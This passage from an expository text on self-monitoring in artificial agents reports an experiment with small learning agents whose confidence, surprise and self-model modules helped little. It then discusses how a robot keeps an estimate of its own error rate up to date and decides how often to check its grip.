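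Xie trained each type of agent 20 times from different random starting points and counted how much food it ate per death. The add-on modules gave no significant benefit in any condition. In the basic test, agents with the modules ate 0.75 pieces of food per death, and agents without them ate 0.74.

The modules' outputs barely changed. In one run that Xie studied in detail, the confidence estimate averaged 0.47, with a standard deviation of only 0.002 over 10,000 steps. The surprise signal soon levelled off and didn't change even when a predator caught the agent. When Xie altered the confidence estimate, the agent's choices hardly changed. Xie suggests that the agents learned to ignore the modules because the outputs came from information the agents already had.

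Xie then made the agents' decisions depend on the modules. Low confidence made the agent explore more, surprise triggered an exchange of information between its fast and slow layers, and the self-model's predictions went into the part that chose actions. These are the results after 50,000 steps in a harder environment, where observations were unreliable, some of the food was poisonous and the predators alternated between aggressive and passive phases:

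| Type of agent | Food eaten per death |
|---|---|
| Modules as add-ons | 0.90 |
| Modules feeding into decisions | 1.08 |
| No modules | 1.03 |
| No modules, larger network | 1.18 |

Agents whose decisions depended on their self-monitoring modules did better than agents that had the modules only as add-ons in 13 of 20 comparisons. The average difference was 0.62 standard deviations, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). The difference between the agents with integrated modules and those with no modules could easily be due to chance (p = 0.67). A larger network without self-monitoring had the highest average, though its lead over the agents with integrated modules wasn't significant either.

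The experiment provides weak evidence that connecting a monitor to an agent's decisions is better than running it separately, and no good evidence that monitoring itself helped. This fits Russell and Wefald's account, in which a signal is useful for an action only if it can change that action, though the change also has to be an improvement. The agents were tiny and their world was simple, so larger agents with harder tasks might benefit more. The simulated world also paused while the agent computed, so the experiment couldn't show whether monitoring would have made the agent too slow to escape a predator.

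A monitor may be more useful if it gives the agent information it doesn't already have. In *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*, Wu and Xiao (2026) trained pairs of agents that had to exchange simple messages to succeed at a shared task. Each agent also received an echo of its own messages. The agents learned to detect when the echo differed from what they had meant to send, much as a comparator does for a reaching hand. They weren't programmed to make this comparison, but Wu and Xiao report that the ability depended on having the echo. An agent can't tell from its intention alone whether a message was garbled on the way, just as Davidson's writer can't tell whether his tenth copy is legible.

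### Keeping a self-model up to date

To decide how often to check its grip, the robot needs to estimate how often it makes errors. This estimate is part of its self-model and can only be based on what has happened so far. A self-model therefore always lags behind the agent, but timestamps make the lag less misleading. If the robot records "the grip was firm at 10.02" instead of "the grip is firm", the record remains true even if the grip slips a second later.

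A self-model also leaves things out. The one in 3-Lisp is unusually detailed because it is a program for the whole interpreter, but des Rivières notes that it doesn't cover how the machine handles errors, stores data or communicates with the outside world. Smith argues that any description of oneself depends on a theory that could have been different. If the robot's designer gives it a single error rate for all boxes, the robot can't represent that damp ones slip more often, however much data it collects.

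Suppose the robot's self-model puts its error rate at 1 per cent, but its gripper has worn down and the true rate is now 4 per cent. With the values in the model above, it keeps checking every 20 steps and loses an average of 0.5 per step. If its self-model had the true rate, it would check every ten steps and lose 0.4. It can detect the difference only by recording its errors and comparing the record with its self-model.

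The agent must also decide how quickly to revise its estimate of its error rate. If it made 10 errors in 1,000 steps before its gripper wore down and 20 in the 500 steps since, combining them gives 30 errors in 1,500 steps, or 2 per cent, which is too low because most of the data come from before the wear. Using only the latest 500 steps gives the correct figure of 4 per cent, but an estimate from so few steps will also vary by chance when nothing is wrong with the gripper.

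An agent that checks its work only periodically may have no record of when an error began. If a robot checks its grip every 20 steps and finds that it has failed, it can't tell which of the last 20 boxes to open and inspect. But if it stores its grip force at every step, it can wait until a check fails and then search the readings for the first bad one.
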